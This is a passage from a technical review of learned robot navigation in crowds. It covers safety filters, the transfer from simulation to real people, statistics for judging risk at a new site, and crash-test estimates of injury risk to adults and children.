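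In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks on solutions computed in advance. As the robot drives, the network uses the current observation or the detected obstacles to estimate the value function in real time. To limit the effect of errors, the network learns only a non-negative correction, which the robot subtracts from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Network errors therefore cannot make a position inside a detected obstacle look safe.

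An error in the network's correction can still make a fast approach look safe. In the wall example, the right correction is 0.5 m. If the network outputs 0.3 m, the value becomes +0.1 and the filter lets the robot continue. Derajić therefore calls the learned functions barrier candidates. For moving obstacles, one method learns a barrier for each pair of robot and obstacle and combines them, so it can handle a changing number of obstacles. But a robot that can avoid each of two people separately may not be able to avoid both at once.

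These methods avoided collisions better than methods based on distance or hand-designed barriers, both in simulation and on ground and aerial robots. The advantage was largest when obstacles were moving and when the robot planned only a short time ahead.

### Keeping a checked stop in reserve

A filter doesn't need to compute every escape route if it always has one that it has already checked. It starts from a state where it has confirmed that the robot can brake safely. When the policy proposes a command, the filter simulates one step of it followed by braking. If that stop is also safe, the robot carries out the command. If not, the robot begins the stop that was already checked. The robot therefore always has a safe command available, as long as the check allows for everything people might do while it brakes.

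Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, built a filter on this principle for a four-legged robot. It predicts the robot's position at 20 moments over a four-second stop and compares each with 120 points from a laser scanner, which gives 2,400 safety margins. It also requires the stop to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe. A smooth minimum then combines the margins c into one number:

$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_i e^{-\kappa c_i}$$

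The filter combines the margins into one number that is never larger than the smallest margin, so if this number is zero or more, every margin is too. The constant κ sets how closely the number follows the smallest margin. Because only one condition remains, the filter can calculate its correction directly. The whole check takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 for an optimisation that handles all the conditions separately.

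Cinun and Hu trained policies on five maps with stationary round obstacles and tested them on three new maps, with 500 episodes each. The first new map had more obstacles, the second had narrower passages, and the third had unfamiliar obstacle shapes and sizes with even tighter gaps. The table gives success rates. Every policy except the unfiltered one had its filter on during both training and testing.

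| Method | More obstacles | Narrower passages | New shapes, tighter gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Barrier on present clearance | 58.8% | 43.2% | 18.0% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| SAFTER with a cruder gradient | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |

On the hardest map, a filter that checked only the robot's current clearance was no better than no filter. Most of the improvement came from checking that the robot could still stop.

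The last row changes only how the policy learns. Training adjusts the policy by asking how a small change in its command would alter the outcome, and the filter affects the answer. Suppose the filter is already limiting the robot's forward speed. Commanding slightly more speed then changes nothing, because the filter removes the extra. The exact gradient includes this effect. For the simple barrier filter above, with a = ∇h, it multiplies changes in the command by

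$$I - \frac{aa^T}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

which removes the part that points towards or away from the obstacle. The cruder gradient treats the filter as if it passed every command through unchanged, so the policy learns from effects that its commands do not have. With the same filter in operation, success on the hardest map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. A filter's value in a new place evidently depends on how the policy learned to work with it.

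Even the full method failed in 38.6% of episodes on that map, including falls and contact with the outer wall as well as collisions with obstacles. The proof behind the filter applies to a simplified robot with continuous checks, but the simulated robot updated its commands ten times a second, and its legs did not follow them exactly.

On two maps of stationary obstacles, a physical robot with the filter reached its goal in 22 and 23 of 30 trials, compared with 19 and 5 for the best alternative. The filter treats everything the scanner detects as stationary during the check, so it doesn't guarantee safety around people who are walking. Cinun and Hu leave moving obstacles to future work.

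### Training with and without a filter

A robot that trains with a filter may never learn to avoid obstacles itself. Yang, Werner and colleagues tested this with a small simulated robot among stationary obstacles. They trained some policies with a barrier filter, some with a penalty for commands that the filter would have changed, and some with both. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test scenes.

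| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. As in the visibility experiment, the policy learned during training to rely on something else to avoid collisions, in this case the filter.

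The penalty largely corrects this by training the policy to choose safe commands even though the filter prevents the collisions. In tests without a filter, policies trained with the penalty alone did about as well as those trained with both the penalty and the filter. Training with both had a clearer advantage when the robot's motion was noisy, with a success rate of 91.7% compared with 87.6%. Keeping the filter on after training still cut failures from 7.3% to 1.0%, so a designer who can run one has little reason to remove it.

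Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DODGER* that the filter should not control the robot during training, because the policy can't learn from the consequences of commands the robot never carries out. In their method, the robot carries out the policy's commands, and the filter only supplies a safer command for comparison. They trained a simulated humanoid among up to 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s. Their method passed 95% success after 114 million steps, while a version of CBF-RL adapted to moving obstacles reached 72.3% after 600 million.

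Much of that gap arose because the adapted version added up penalties over all the obstacles. A variant that penalised only the most critical obstacle passed 95% after 277 million steps. As with the closeness penalties discussed earlier, a penalty that grows with the size of the crowd can interfere with learning.

The choice of barrier also affected the results. With a barrier based on the collision cone, the construction used in velocity obstacles, the robot collided in only 1% of episodes but ran out of time in 76%. The barrier that Park, Lee and colleagues used accounts for distance as well as relative velocity, so it is less restrictive when an obstacle is far away or moving slowly relative to the robot.

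### Barriers on the worst outcomes

A barrier on the gap needs to know how each person will move, but people sometimes veer without warning. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, treat the quantity H = ḣ + αh, which the ordinary condition keeps at zero or above, as uncertain. Their filter requires the conditional value-at-risk of H, its average over the worst share β of outcomes, to be at least zero. If H follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition is

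$$\mu - \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta))}{\beta}\,\sigma \ge 0$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. With β at 0.5, the mean must be at least 0.8 standard deviations above zero. With β at 0.1, it must be 1.75 above, so the robot has to be more careful. The filter applies the condition separately to three possibilities for each person: continuing as expected, veering left and veering right.

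The policy chooses a command and, for each nearby person, a risk level β and an extra safety distance. It learns all of these using gradients that include the filter's effect. The test scene was a 12 m square with 20 simulated people who did not cooperate and moved at 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. The table gives results over 500 episodes.

| Robot | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter without a learned policy | 57.0% | 43.0% |
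| CrowdNav++ | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| CrowdNav++ with a filter added after training | 68.6% | 31.4% |
| DiffCVaR's network without a filter | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| DiffCVaR with fixed risk and distance | 84.8% | 14.4% |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% |

Adding a filter to the already trained CrowdNav++ policy prevented only about one collision in seven. The filter considered only the three nearest people, and it relaxed its condition when no command could satisfy it. When that happened, the policy had often already driven the robot into a position with no good way out. Training with the filter worked much better, especially when the policy could adjust the safety distance. Adjusting the distance alone raised success to 92.0%, while adjusting the risk alone barely changed it.

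The trained system also performed fairly well in a denser crowd. With 30 people instead of 20, it succeeded in 88.2% of episodes and collided in 7.8%, whereas an ordinary learned policy collided in 57.6%. It is unclear how much the filter slows the robot, because the published tables give average crossing times of both 6.9 and 14.4 seconds for what appears to be the same policy in the 20-person crowd. The version without a filter took 6.4 seconds.

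Wang, Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the risk over a whole episode. If the risk levels add up to at most β at every step, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least (1 − β)^K. Their experiments set β to 0.5, and a 6.9-second crossing has 69 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe crossing is below one in a million, even with their tighter version of the formula. Guaranteeing 95% with the simpler formula would require a β of about 0.0007. The 97.0% success rate is therefore good experimental evidence, but the guarantee adds almost nothing to it. The simulator also gave the filter the true probabilities of people's movements, which a real robot would have to estimate.

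### Which filters have met real people

These studies differ in whether they used the filter after training and in what the robot had to avoid.

| Method | Filter on after training? | Simulated obstacles | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-RL | Optional | Stationary | Humanoid, stationary obstacles and stairs, filter off |
| DODGER | No | Moving | Humanoid among five walking people |
| DiffCVaR | Yes | Moving | None |
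| SAFTER | Yes | Stationary | Four-legged robot, stationary obstacles |
| Derajić's methods | Yes, with programmed controllers | Stationary and moving | Ground and aerial robots |

The humanoid trained with DODGER reached its goal without touching any of the five people, but the published run is a single demonstration. Its barrier value fell below zero three times. Perception errors caused two of these drops, and the third involved a person walking at about 0.9 m/s, when nothing in training had moved faster than 0.8 m/s. Pedestrians ordinarily walk faster than 0.9 m/s, which would have taken the policy further outside its training.

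In *Safe-SAGE*, Yang, Bena and colleagues (2026) ran a filter on a four-legged robot among people in a hallway. The filter keeps a wider margin around people than around objects and continues to track people for a time after they leave the camera's view. But the filter had no learned navigation policy to correct. None of these studies tested a learned policy with an active filter among real people.

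### What the guarantee depends on

A guarantee that the robot will have stopped before any contact depends on a few assumptions, each of which can fail at a new site.

| Premise | What could break it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves faster than the assumed limit | Runners, children, cyclists | Measure speeds at the site |
| The robot detects everyone who could reach it before it stops | Blind corners, people hidden behind others | Test the sensors at the site |
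| The robot brakes as modelled | Wet floors, ramps, heavy loads | Measure stopping distances |
| The filter always finds a safe command in time | Slow computation, conflicting conditions | Time the software and log every failure |

The assumption about people's maximum **speed** is the easiest to carry over to a new crowd, because a designer can choose a high limit. But a higher limit requires more space. Allowing for a runner at 3 m/s raises the clearance in the stopping example from 2.5 to 4.3 m. A limit of 2 m/s may be reasonable in an office but too low in a school.

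**Braking** depends on the robot and the floor rather than on the crowd, so the assumed braking rate will usually hold in a new crowd but may not hold in a new place. An error in the assumed rate has a large effect. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 2.2 seconds to stop, and the required clearance rises to 4.5 m.

Detection is the most fragile part, since it depends on the light, the layout and how people block the view, and the filter can't react to someone the robot hasn't seen. A designer can reduce this dependence by having the robot treat every hidden space as if a person might walk out of it. The stopping formula then limits a robot 1 m from a blind doorway to 0.37 m/s.

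A filter can't always find a command that meets all its conditions. In training by Park, Lee and colleagues, no such command was found in 0.4% of the filter's calculations. A designer has to decide in advance what the robot does then. Braking is a natural choice, but it keeps the safety guarantee only if the robot has already checked that it can stop. The filter must also run often enough. At CrowdNav's rate of four commands per second, a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 38 cm between commands.

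None of the listed premises concerns whether people react to the robot, which avoidance rule they follow or whether they walk in groups. Changes in these behaviors caused large increases in collisions for learned policies. If a strict filter's premises hold, such changes can delay the robot or make it freeze, but they cannot make it drive into someone.

A sceptic could reply that the premises are just another set of assumptions about an unfamiliar place. But engineers can check them separately from the policy. They can measure stopping distances in an afternoon, without a crowd, and the results stay valid when someone retrains the network. The same is not true of a policy's collision rate, which can change with every retraining and every crowd. If engineers can bound how often each premise fails, they can also bound the risk:

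$$P(\text{contact while moving}) \le P(\text{too fast}) + P(\text{undetected}) + P(\text{brakes fail}) + P(\text{no safe command})$$

The sum holds even if the failures are related, as they may be in a dense crowd, where people can hide one another from the robot and also leave it no safe command. The sum also shows which part of the system most needs improving. If the robot misses a person in one encounter out of 1,000, the bound can't fall below that rate, however reliable the brakes are.

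Formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic, as Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge. They turn their proofs into monitors that check the model while the robot runs. A monitor could, for example, compare each measured stop with the assumed braking rate and lower the robot's top speed if the brakes are weaker than expected. It can't reliably detect a person whom the sensors have missed.

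Checking the policy and the filter separately also covers only contact while the robot is moving. The two together determine whether the robot still reaches its destination and how often it brakes in front of people, so they have to be tested together in the crowd where the robot will work.

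## Moving from the simulator to real people

In most of the tests described so far, the simulator gave the robot everyone's exact position. A physical robot has to detect people from noisy sensor data. Kabir and Mysorewala, who compared more than 100 learned approaches, name the transfer from simulation to hardware as one of the field's continuing difficulties. Most groups attempt zero-shot transfer, running the policy on the robot without further training.

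### From a laser scan to a command

The robot that Yao and colleagues used is a useful example because its parts are cheap and ordinary. It has wheels that let it move in any direction and a flat laser scanner that turns about six times a second. After each turn, four programs run in sequence:

1. A detector called DR-SPAAM picks out the people in the scan.
2. A tracker works out which detections belong to the same person and estimates how each person is moving.
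3. The predictor extends everyone's path, and the robot updates the uncertainty zones as it did in simulation.
4. The policy chooses a velocity, which the software limits and smooths before sending it to the wheels.

An error in the first program carries through to the other three. DR-SPAAM's designers report an average precision of 70.3%. The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and the builder chooses how high the score must be. A low threshold finds more people but also produces detections where nobody is standing. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. At 70.3%, no threshold avoids both missed people and false detections, though the figure doesn't mean that the detector misses three people in ten. If the detector misses someone, the policy treats the spot as free floor, and if it reports someone who isn't there, the robot brakes or swerves unnecessarily.

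Detections also flicker from one scan to the next. The tracker fills short gaps by extrapolating the person's position from their last estimated velocity. To remove false detections, Yao and colleagues keep a track only if more than 90% of its scans contain a valid detection.

That rule can also remove real people. Suppose the detector finds a particular person in 95% of scans and its misses are independent. After ten scans, or 1.7 seconds, a single miss is enough to drop the track, so it has only a 60% chance of meeting the rule. After ten seconds, that chance is about 92%. The robot is therefore most likely to ignore people who have just come into view, when its uncertainty zones are also least reliable.

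Velocity is harder to measure than position. If each position is off by about 5 cm, a velocity calculated from two successive scans is off by about 0.4 m/s, a third of normal walking speed. Averaging over more scans reduces the error, but the robot then takes longer to detect that someone has stopped. In one demonstration, a person walked around Yao and colleagues' robot and then stood still behind it, and the uncertainty zone took about three seconds to shrink to almost nothing. This lag only made the robot more cautious than necessary, but a similar lag when someone sets off suddenly would be dangerous.

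The policy had trained with goals inside a 12 m room, so a goal farther away would have been an unfamiliar input. For longer trips, Yao and colleagues kept moving the goal so that it stayed 5 m ahead, and the robot drove more than 20 m across an outdoor terrace. It slowed for a person crossing its path and passed behind them. It also drove through dense groups to reach its goal. But they do not report a collision rate for these runs, so it is unclear whether the 2.9% collision rate from simulation applies on the terrace. They plan to record how often a person has to intervene in later tests.

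### Missing data, a narrow view and delay

Sensors often return no reading for part of a scene, and the software has to fill the gap with some value. VOP-Nav, a system for four-legged robots by Wu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses the laser scanner's maximum range for any direction without a reading. If the scanner misses a person in that direction, the system treats the space as open floor. Using a short range instead would be safer, but the robot might stop at every flaw in the data.

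Wang and colleagues, who trained their policy on pedestrian movements replayed from videos, tested a narrower view in simulation. When the policy's map covered only the 90° in front of the robot, success fell from 91.4% to 88.9%, mostly because the robot ran out of time more often. The policy still received the positions of people all around the robot, so this test does not cover someone approaching unseen from behind. Their physical robot starts tracking a person only when its camera and laser scanner both detect them. This reduces false detections, but someone who overtakes the robot presumably stays untracked until they walk into the camera's view.

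Delay increases the clearance a robot needs, as the stopping formula shows. When a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.3 m/s approach each other, every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 23 cm to that clearance. Training in CrowdNav never requires a policy to allow for this delay.

### Trials that counted failures

Wang and colleagues ran their policy on a four-legged robot in one indoor and one outdoor scene. The robot had to reach a goal 8 to 10 m away through five scripted encounters with people, and they tested each steering method on every encounter twice per scene. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 m of a person, which is stricter than counting contacts. The table gives the number of successes.

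| Steering method | Indoors | Outdoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on replayed people | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| Policy trained among Trajectron++ people | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| Programmed planner | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 20 |

The programmed planner treated people as stationary obstacles, so it often held its course until someone was close. Both learned policies received people's velocities, so they could slow down or move aside earlier. The planner's poor result therefore mainly shows that knowing people's velocities helps. A planner that also used velocities, such as ORCA, would have been harder to beat.

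The difference between the two learned policies is less certain. If they were equally reliable, a gap of at least four successes would still appear in about 18% of such experiments. However, the policy that succeeded more often here also did better in the Arena simulator.

All three methods also ran with the same collision monitor, a separate component that can slow or stop a robot when something gets too close. Wang and colleagues do not report how often it intervened, so some of the 19 successes may be partly due to the monitor.

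The replay policy's one failure came from a speed limit. In simulation it drove at 1.28 m/s on average, but the physical robot could not exceed 0.5 m/s. Suppose the robot has to move 0.6 m to get out of someone's way. At 1.28 m/s this takes about half a second, and a person walking at 1.3 m/s covers 0.6 m in that time. At 0.5 m/s it takes 1.2 seconds, and the person covers almost 1.6 m. The policy had learned when to start moving aside at the higher speed, so it started too late on the slower robot. A builder who lowers a robot's top speed as a precaution also needs to train the policy with the lower limit.

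VOP-Nav moves much faster and doesn't use a person detector. One network takes several successive laser scans and estimates which velocities are safe in each direction, meaning those outside every velocity obstacle. The policy takes this estimate as input and was also rewarded during training for choosing safe velocities. The policy controls the robot's leg joints directly, 50 times a second. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* describes a system that also goes directly from laser scans to commands, on the grounds that a robot can't realistically know people's exact positions and velocities. Its network learns to estimate where people are while it learns to drive.

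Wu and colleagues measured in simulation how much perception errors affect collisions. They trained eight policies with the network's estimates and eight with the true safe velocities. Using the true values lowered the average collision rate from 19.6% to 14.2% in the training scene and from 23.6% to 15.0% in an office where furniture blocked the view. In an open square with 20 people, however, the rate rose from 16.6% to 20.3%, possibly because the true safe region changes too abruptly in a dense crowd to be a good guide. The network was least reliable in the square, where 24% of the velocities it classed as safe were unsafe, compared with 8% to 16% in the other scenes.

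Wu and colleagues ran their trials with real people in controlled settings, because the robot moves aggressively and could have alarmed the public. Indoors, seven participants moved freely among 12 brick obstacles in a 20 by 8 m area and were told to step into the robot's path. The robot reached its goal in all 15 trials. Outdoors, eight participants walked in a small grove or along a 3 m wide path and were allowed to interfere. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, collided in two, and ran out of time in one after waiting at a very narrow passage.

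The policy's perfect indoor score is better than its result in any simulated scene, but the real crowd was much sparser, with one person per 23 m² compared with one per 4 m² in the simulated square. The robot also relied on an external motion-capture system, which ordinary buildings don't have, to measure its position and speed.

The robot averaged about 1.4 m/s in both places, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 m/s in the simulated scenes. Wu and colleagues give four reasons for the gap between simulation and reality:

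- Real people stop, turn, speed up or block the way on purpose, so the robot has to slow down or wait more often.
- The laser scans contain fewer points than in simulation, and some directions are empty.
- Outdoors, the robot estimates its own position and speed from its sensors, and the errors build up when it moves fast.
- Computing delays, worn feet, friction and uneven ground change how the legs carry out commands.

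They attribute both outdoor collisions mainly to the third reason. A robot that misjudges its own speed and the direction of its goal can choose a bad velocity even if it detects everyone. The explanation is plausible, but the terrain and people's movements also differed between the two settings. Even a robot equally reliable in both settings would produce a gap this large about 22% of the time. Repeating the indoor trials without motion capture would test this explanation directly.

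Wu and colleagues also tested the robot in extreme situations. It stopped when someone hidden from view threw an obstacle into its path 1 m ahead, and it avoided contact while two people repeatedly blocked its way. These were single demonstrations rather than counted trials.

### What a successful run can show

Many papers offer only demonstrations. Shen and colleagues show one run without a collision in an indoor exhibition venue, using the same detector as Yao and colleagues. They state that the run confirms that the policy can work with real laser data, but not that it outperforms other methods. Xia and colleagues describe two runs of the policy they trained in NavIsaacLab, one through a busy school corridor and one around a crowded lobby, but give no success rate.

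A run like this is good evidence that the sensors, software and motors work together, which is a real achievement with a policy that had previously driven only in a simulator. But it is very weak evidence of safety, because a robot that fails half the time needs only two attempts, on average, to produce a successful video. Readers can learn much more from a demonstration if the robot's designers also publish the number of attempts and describe the failures.

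### Learning on the physical robot

A robot could avoid many of these problems by learning among real people. In *DR-MPC*, Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) object both to simulated people who make way for the robot and to those who ignore it, and conclude that policies trained in simulation are unfit for deployment. The trials by Wang and Wu suggest that this conclusion is too strong for basic collision avoidance, but neither set of trials tested whether the robots had learned to influence people well.

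Because an untrained policy behaves almost at random, DR-MPC starts from a programmed controller that follows a marked path inside a corridor free of fixed obstacles. The network proposes six avoidance commands, which combine a slow or fast speed with a left turn, a right turn or a roughly straight course. It selects one and blends it with the controller's command:

$$a = \alpha\,a_{avoid} + (1-\alpha)\,a_{MPC}$$

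At the start of training, a built-in offset of −0.66 keeps α small, so the learned command makes up at most 34% of the blend and often none of it. The robot therefore mostly follows the path. Training can raise the offset as the avoidance commands improve.

A second safeguard applies in unfamiliar situations. The robot compares its present situation with all the situations it has stored, using its network's representation of each. The present situation counts as unfamiliar if its distance from the 100th most similar stored one is greater than the typical distance between one moment and the next. The robot then simulates the next two seconds under its proposed command, assuming that people keep walking as they are. If the command would bring the robot too close to someone, the robot instead uses the safe command nearest to the path-following one.

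The robot also receives a penalty for coming too close to a person, so it can learn from near misses. After a failure, it moves back to the nearest acceptable position and continues from there, which is faster than returning to the start.

These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. The two-second check assumes that nobody turns, and it stops applying once a situation becomes familiar. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may still collide while exploring familiar situations. In their simulations, more than 95% of situations counted as familiar by the end of training. Leaving the check on permanently would protect people better, but the policy would learn less about the consequences of its own commands. Training with safety filters led to the same conflict.

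The reward directly penalises the robot for disturbing people. If a person slows from 1.3 to 0.8 m/s, the robot loses 2.8 points, slightly more than it gains for half a metre of progress. This penalty is close to the burden limit in the definition of safe generalisation, although it also counts changes that people would have made anyway. The relative sizes of two other penalties are harder to defend. The robot loses 15 points for hitting a person and 20 for barely moving for a while. The second penalty discourages freezing, but a robot that has to choose between the two would score better by hitting someone.

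With about 2.5 hours of experience among six simulated people, DR-MPC clearly outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that adds learned corrections to the controller's commands. ORCA had the highest success rate, partly because the simulated people also used ORCA. On the physical robot, Han and colleagues used less than four hours of data and no simulation. They report that the robot handled various crowded situations with few errors.

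Four hours is about 1/350 of the simulated time that Yao and colleagues' policy needed, so learning among people is practical. But in so little time the robot meets few unusual events. An encounter that happens once in ten hours has only a one in three chance of coming up during training. Simulation can supply such encounters safely, so it would be sensible to train in a simulator first and then use a few supervised hours on site to learn how people there respond.

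### What cameras and pretrained models add

Most of the policies described so far represent people as points or discs. The input is then almost identical for a child, a wheelchair user and a tall adult if they are in the same place and move the same way. A queue appears as a row of people standing still, and the space between two of them looks like a way through.

Cameras can capture some of the missing information. Xia and colleagues' robot, whose policy uses body direction, has two cameras, each with a 60° view. In the school corridor, it predicted that an oncoming pedestrian would move to one side and adjusted its course early. The policy in *SNAP*, which receives a map labelled with hazardous ground, transferred to a four-legged robot without further training. But that map was prepared in advance, and *SNAP* leaves building it from camera images to future work.

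*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) gives the most varied demonstrations among real people. Its robot drove through a crowded subway station, a shopping mall and an outdoor gym where people often blocked its way. On the 109 m mall route, it avoided a pedestrian who suddenly came round a blind corner. The paper describes these runs individually, so they do not show how often the robot fails.

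Its comparison with other methods comes from simulation, where the policy succeeded in 95% of episodes on long routes through an office. DRL-VO, a learned policy that uses velocity obstacles, succeeded in 75%, and ViNT, a general navigation model pretrained on recordings from many robots, in 41%. Broad visual pretraining evidently does not replace training in avoiding people, though the comparison may be somewhat unfair to ViNT because the simulated images may be unlike the real ones it was trained on.

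Vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text, can answer questions about a picture, such as whether the people in it are queuing. But they are slow and sometimes wrong. If a model takes one second to answer, a person walking at 1.3 m/s has moved 1.3 m by then. These models are therefore better suited to identifying things that change slowly, such as where a queue is or who is using a wheelchair, than to predicting someone's next step.

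*G2-Nav* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess which areas the robot can cross and what the people are doing. The system writes the result into a cost map, a grid that gives each cell a score for how strongly the robot should avoid it. An ordinary planner, rather than the model, then looks for a path with a low total score. For example, high scores in the gaps of a queue would send the robot around the end. A separate safety check runs much more often than the model, to catch dangers that arise while the model is still working. *G2-Nav* reports safe and efficient navigation in real-world experiments. Its main advantage for builders is that they can inspect the cost map to see why the robot took a detour.

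There is still little evidence that these models make robots safer around the people that position-only policies misread. The review *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) finds that tests designed for collision avoidance do not measure whether a robot understands social context, or whether reasoning in language improves its navigation. Few of the tests it covers take place in the real world. In one exception, the Social Navigation Protocol, people rate whether the robot behaved as they expected. Wang and Wu did not look at children, wheelchair users or queues separately in their counted trials.

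A direct test would stage each of these cases and run the same robot with and without the language model's cost map, counting how often it cuts through the queue or passes too close to the wheelchair. Until such results exist, a builder can limit the harm from the model's errors by letting it raise the penalty for entering an area but never lower it. If the model wrongly detects a queue, the robot usually just takes a longer route. If it misses a real one, the robot is about as safe as it would have been without the model.

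## Deciding whether it may enter a new place

Whoever runs a hospital, a station or a shopping street has to decide whether to admit a robot before anyone has seen it work there. The evidence is usually a collision rate from a simulator, a few dozen trials with real people, and the operator's record at other sites. Simple statistics can show how high the risk could still be, given this evidence.

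### How much a test result proves

Wang and colleagues' policy, trained on replayed pedestrians, succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a physical robot. That is a rate of 95%, but with so few trials luck can move the figure a long way from the rate that thousands of trials would show. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the long-run rate, using the observed rate p̂, the number of trials n and z = 1.96:

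$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 76% to 99%. The robot might fail one trial in four or one in a hundred, and a site manager can't tell which from 20 trials.

Some risk also remains after a run of trials without collisions. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of n collision-free trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. After 300 collision-free trials, the bound is 1%. A single collision among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

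Even a low collision rate produces many collisions at a busy site. A robot making 200 crossings a day with a 3% collision rate, about what Yao and colleagues' policy achieved in simulation, would have six collisions a day. Testers would need 18,000 crossings without a collision, or 90 days of driving, to show that the robot would have less than one collision a month. They would need three years without a collision to show that it would have less than one a year.

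No trial at a site will last that long before the decision. To be confident of very low rates, engineers therefore have to rely partly on things they can check without a crowd, such as stopping distances, and partly on making the remaining collisions less harmful.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Two hundred crossings in one day, among the same staff and in the same light, tell a tester less than 200 crossings on different days. If m crossings share a day and their outcomes have a correlation of c, then n crossings are worth roughly

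$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 200 crossings in one day are worth about 18. Spread over 20 days, they are worth about 138.

### When the new place differs from the test

More trials narrow the interval around the estimated collision rate, but only for the conditions tested. In the visibility experiment, that interval was 0.7% to 1.3% after 3,750 episodes with people who avoided the robot. The same policies collided in almost half of episodes when people did not react to it.

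A collision rate is an average over the conditions in which the robot drives. If a share qₖ of crossings at the new site takes place in condition k, where the robot collides at a rate rₖ, the site's overall rate is

$$R_{site} = \sum_k q_k r_k$$

A robot might collide in 0.5% of crossings at quiet times and 5% in the rush hour. A test with a tenth of its crossings in the rush hour would measure a collision rate of 0.95%. At a site where half the crossings are in the rush hour, the rate would be 2.75%, even though the robot and the people behave just as they did in the test.

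A condition that never came up in the test is worse, because its rate could be anything up to 100%. If a share q of the site's crossings involves something untested, the most that n clean trials can guarantee is

$$R_{site} \le (1-q)\frac{3}{n} + q$$

After 3,000 trials without a collision, the first term of the bound is about 0.1%. If 2% of crossings at the site involve something new, the bound is 2.1%, or at most about four collisions a day at 200 crossings. Finding out what is different about the site and testing the robot on it would lower the bound more than another 3,000 trials of the old kind, which would hardly change it.

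### How badly a collision can hurt someone

Six collisions a day could be harmless or could break several bones. To assess the risk of injury, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a service robot into dummies at a Swiss car-testing centre. The robot weighed 60 kg alone, similar to a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with an adult dummy riding on it. It hit the dummies with a flat nylon plate. The child dummy was 1.05 m tall and weighed 15 kg, like a child of three to five, and the adult dummy weighed 81.5 kg.

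The tests used impact speeds of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The fastest represents a head-on collision between a robot moving at about 1.5 m/s and a person moving at about 1.6 m/s. The table gives the estimated probability of injury. "Serious" means level 3 or above on the scale that car testers use.

| Impact | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg robot: serious injury | very low | very low | 14% |
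| Child's chest, 133 kg robot: serious injury | not significant | not significant | 50.8% |
| Child's chest, 60 kg robot: serious injury | not significant | not significant | 32.4% |
| Adult's shin, 133 kg robot: fracture | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. Each is based on only a few impacts, and Paez-Granados and Billard converted forces and deformations into probabilities using curves derived from adult injuries. They scaled these curves for the child because data on injured children are scarce. They had no female dummy. They estimate that a fracture is 1.68 times as likely for men over 70 and 1.89 times as likely for women over 70.

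Their main conclusion is that an impact speed below about 1.5 m/s, or an absorbent cover, can keep the risk of serious injury from the impact itself below 5%. That figure excludes a broken shin, which counts as a moderate injury and had an estimated probability of 14.9% at 1.5 m/s.

The limit also applies to the combined speed of the robot and the person. In a model fitted to the head impacts, a child's risk of a skull fracture reaches 5% at a relative speed of 1.41 m/s. If a child is walking towards the robot at 1.1 m/s, the robot reaches that limit at about 0.3 m/s. If the robot is driving at 1 m/s, they collide at 2.1 m/s, but if it has stopped, they collide at 1.1 m/s. A safety filter that guarantees only that the robot will be at rest before contact can therefore still prevent a serious injury. A child running at 1.5 m/s would exceed the limit even if the robot were parked, so the robot's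 cover also affects safety. In the model, rubber reduced the head's peak acceleration by up to 82%.

Making the robot lighter helps less than one might expect. In a collision between a robot of mass m_r and a head of mass m_h, the model uses the combined mass

$$m = \left(\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}\right)^{-1}$$

The child dummy's head weighed 2.7 kg. The effective combined mass in a collision is 2.65 kg with a 133 kg robot and only falls to 2.38 kg with a 20 kg robot, because the head is much lighter than either. The model's injury risk falls substantially only for robots under 10 kg, and most robots that carry anything are heavier than that. Mass mattered more for the chest, as the difference between 50.8% and 32.4% in the table suggests. The model was based on only three head impacts, and it predicts that a small child would be concussed at 0.15 m/s, which seems implausible. It is therefore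 better for comparing designs than for setting an exact speed limit.

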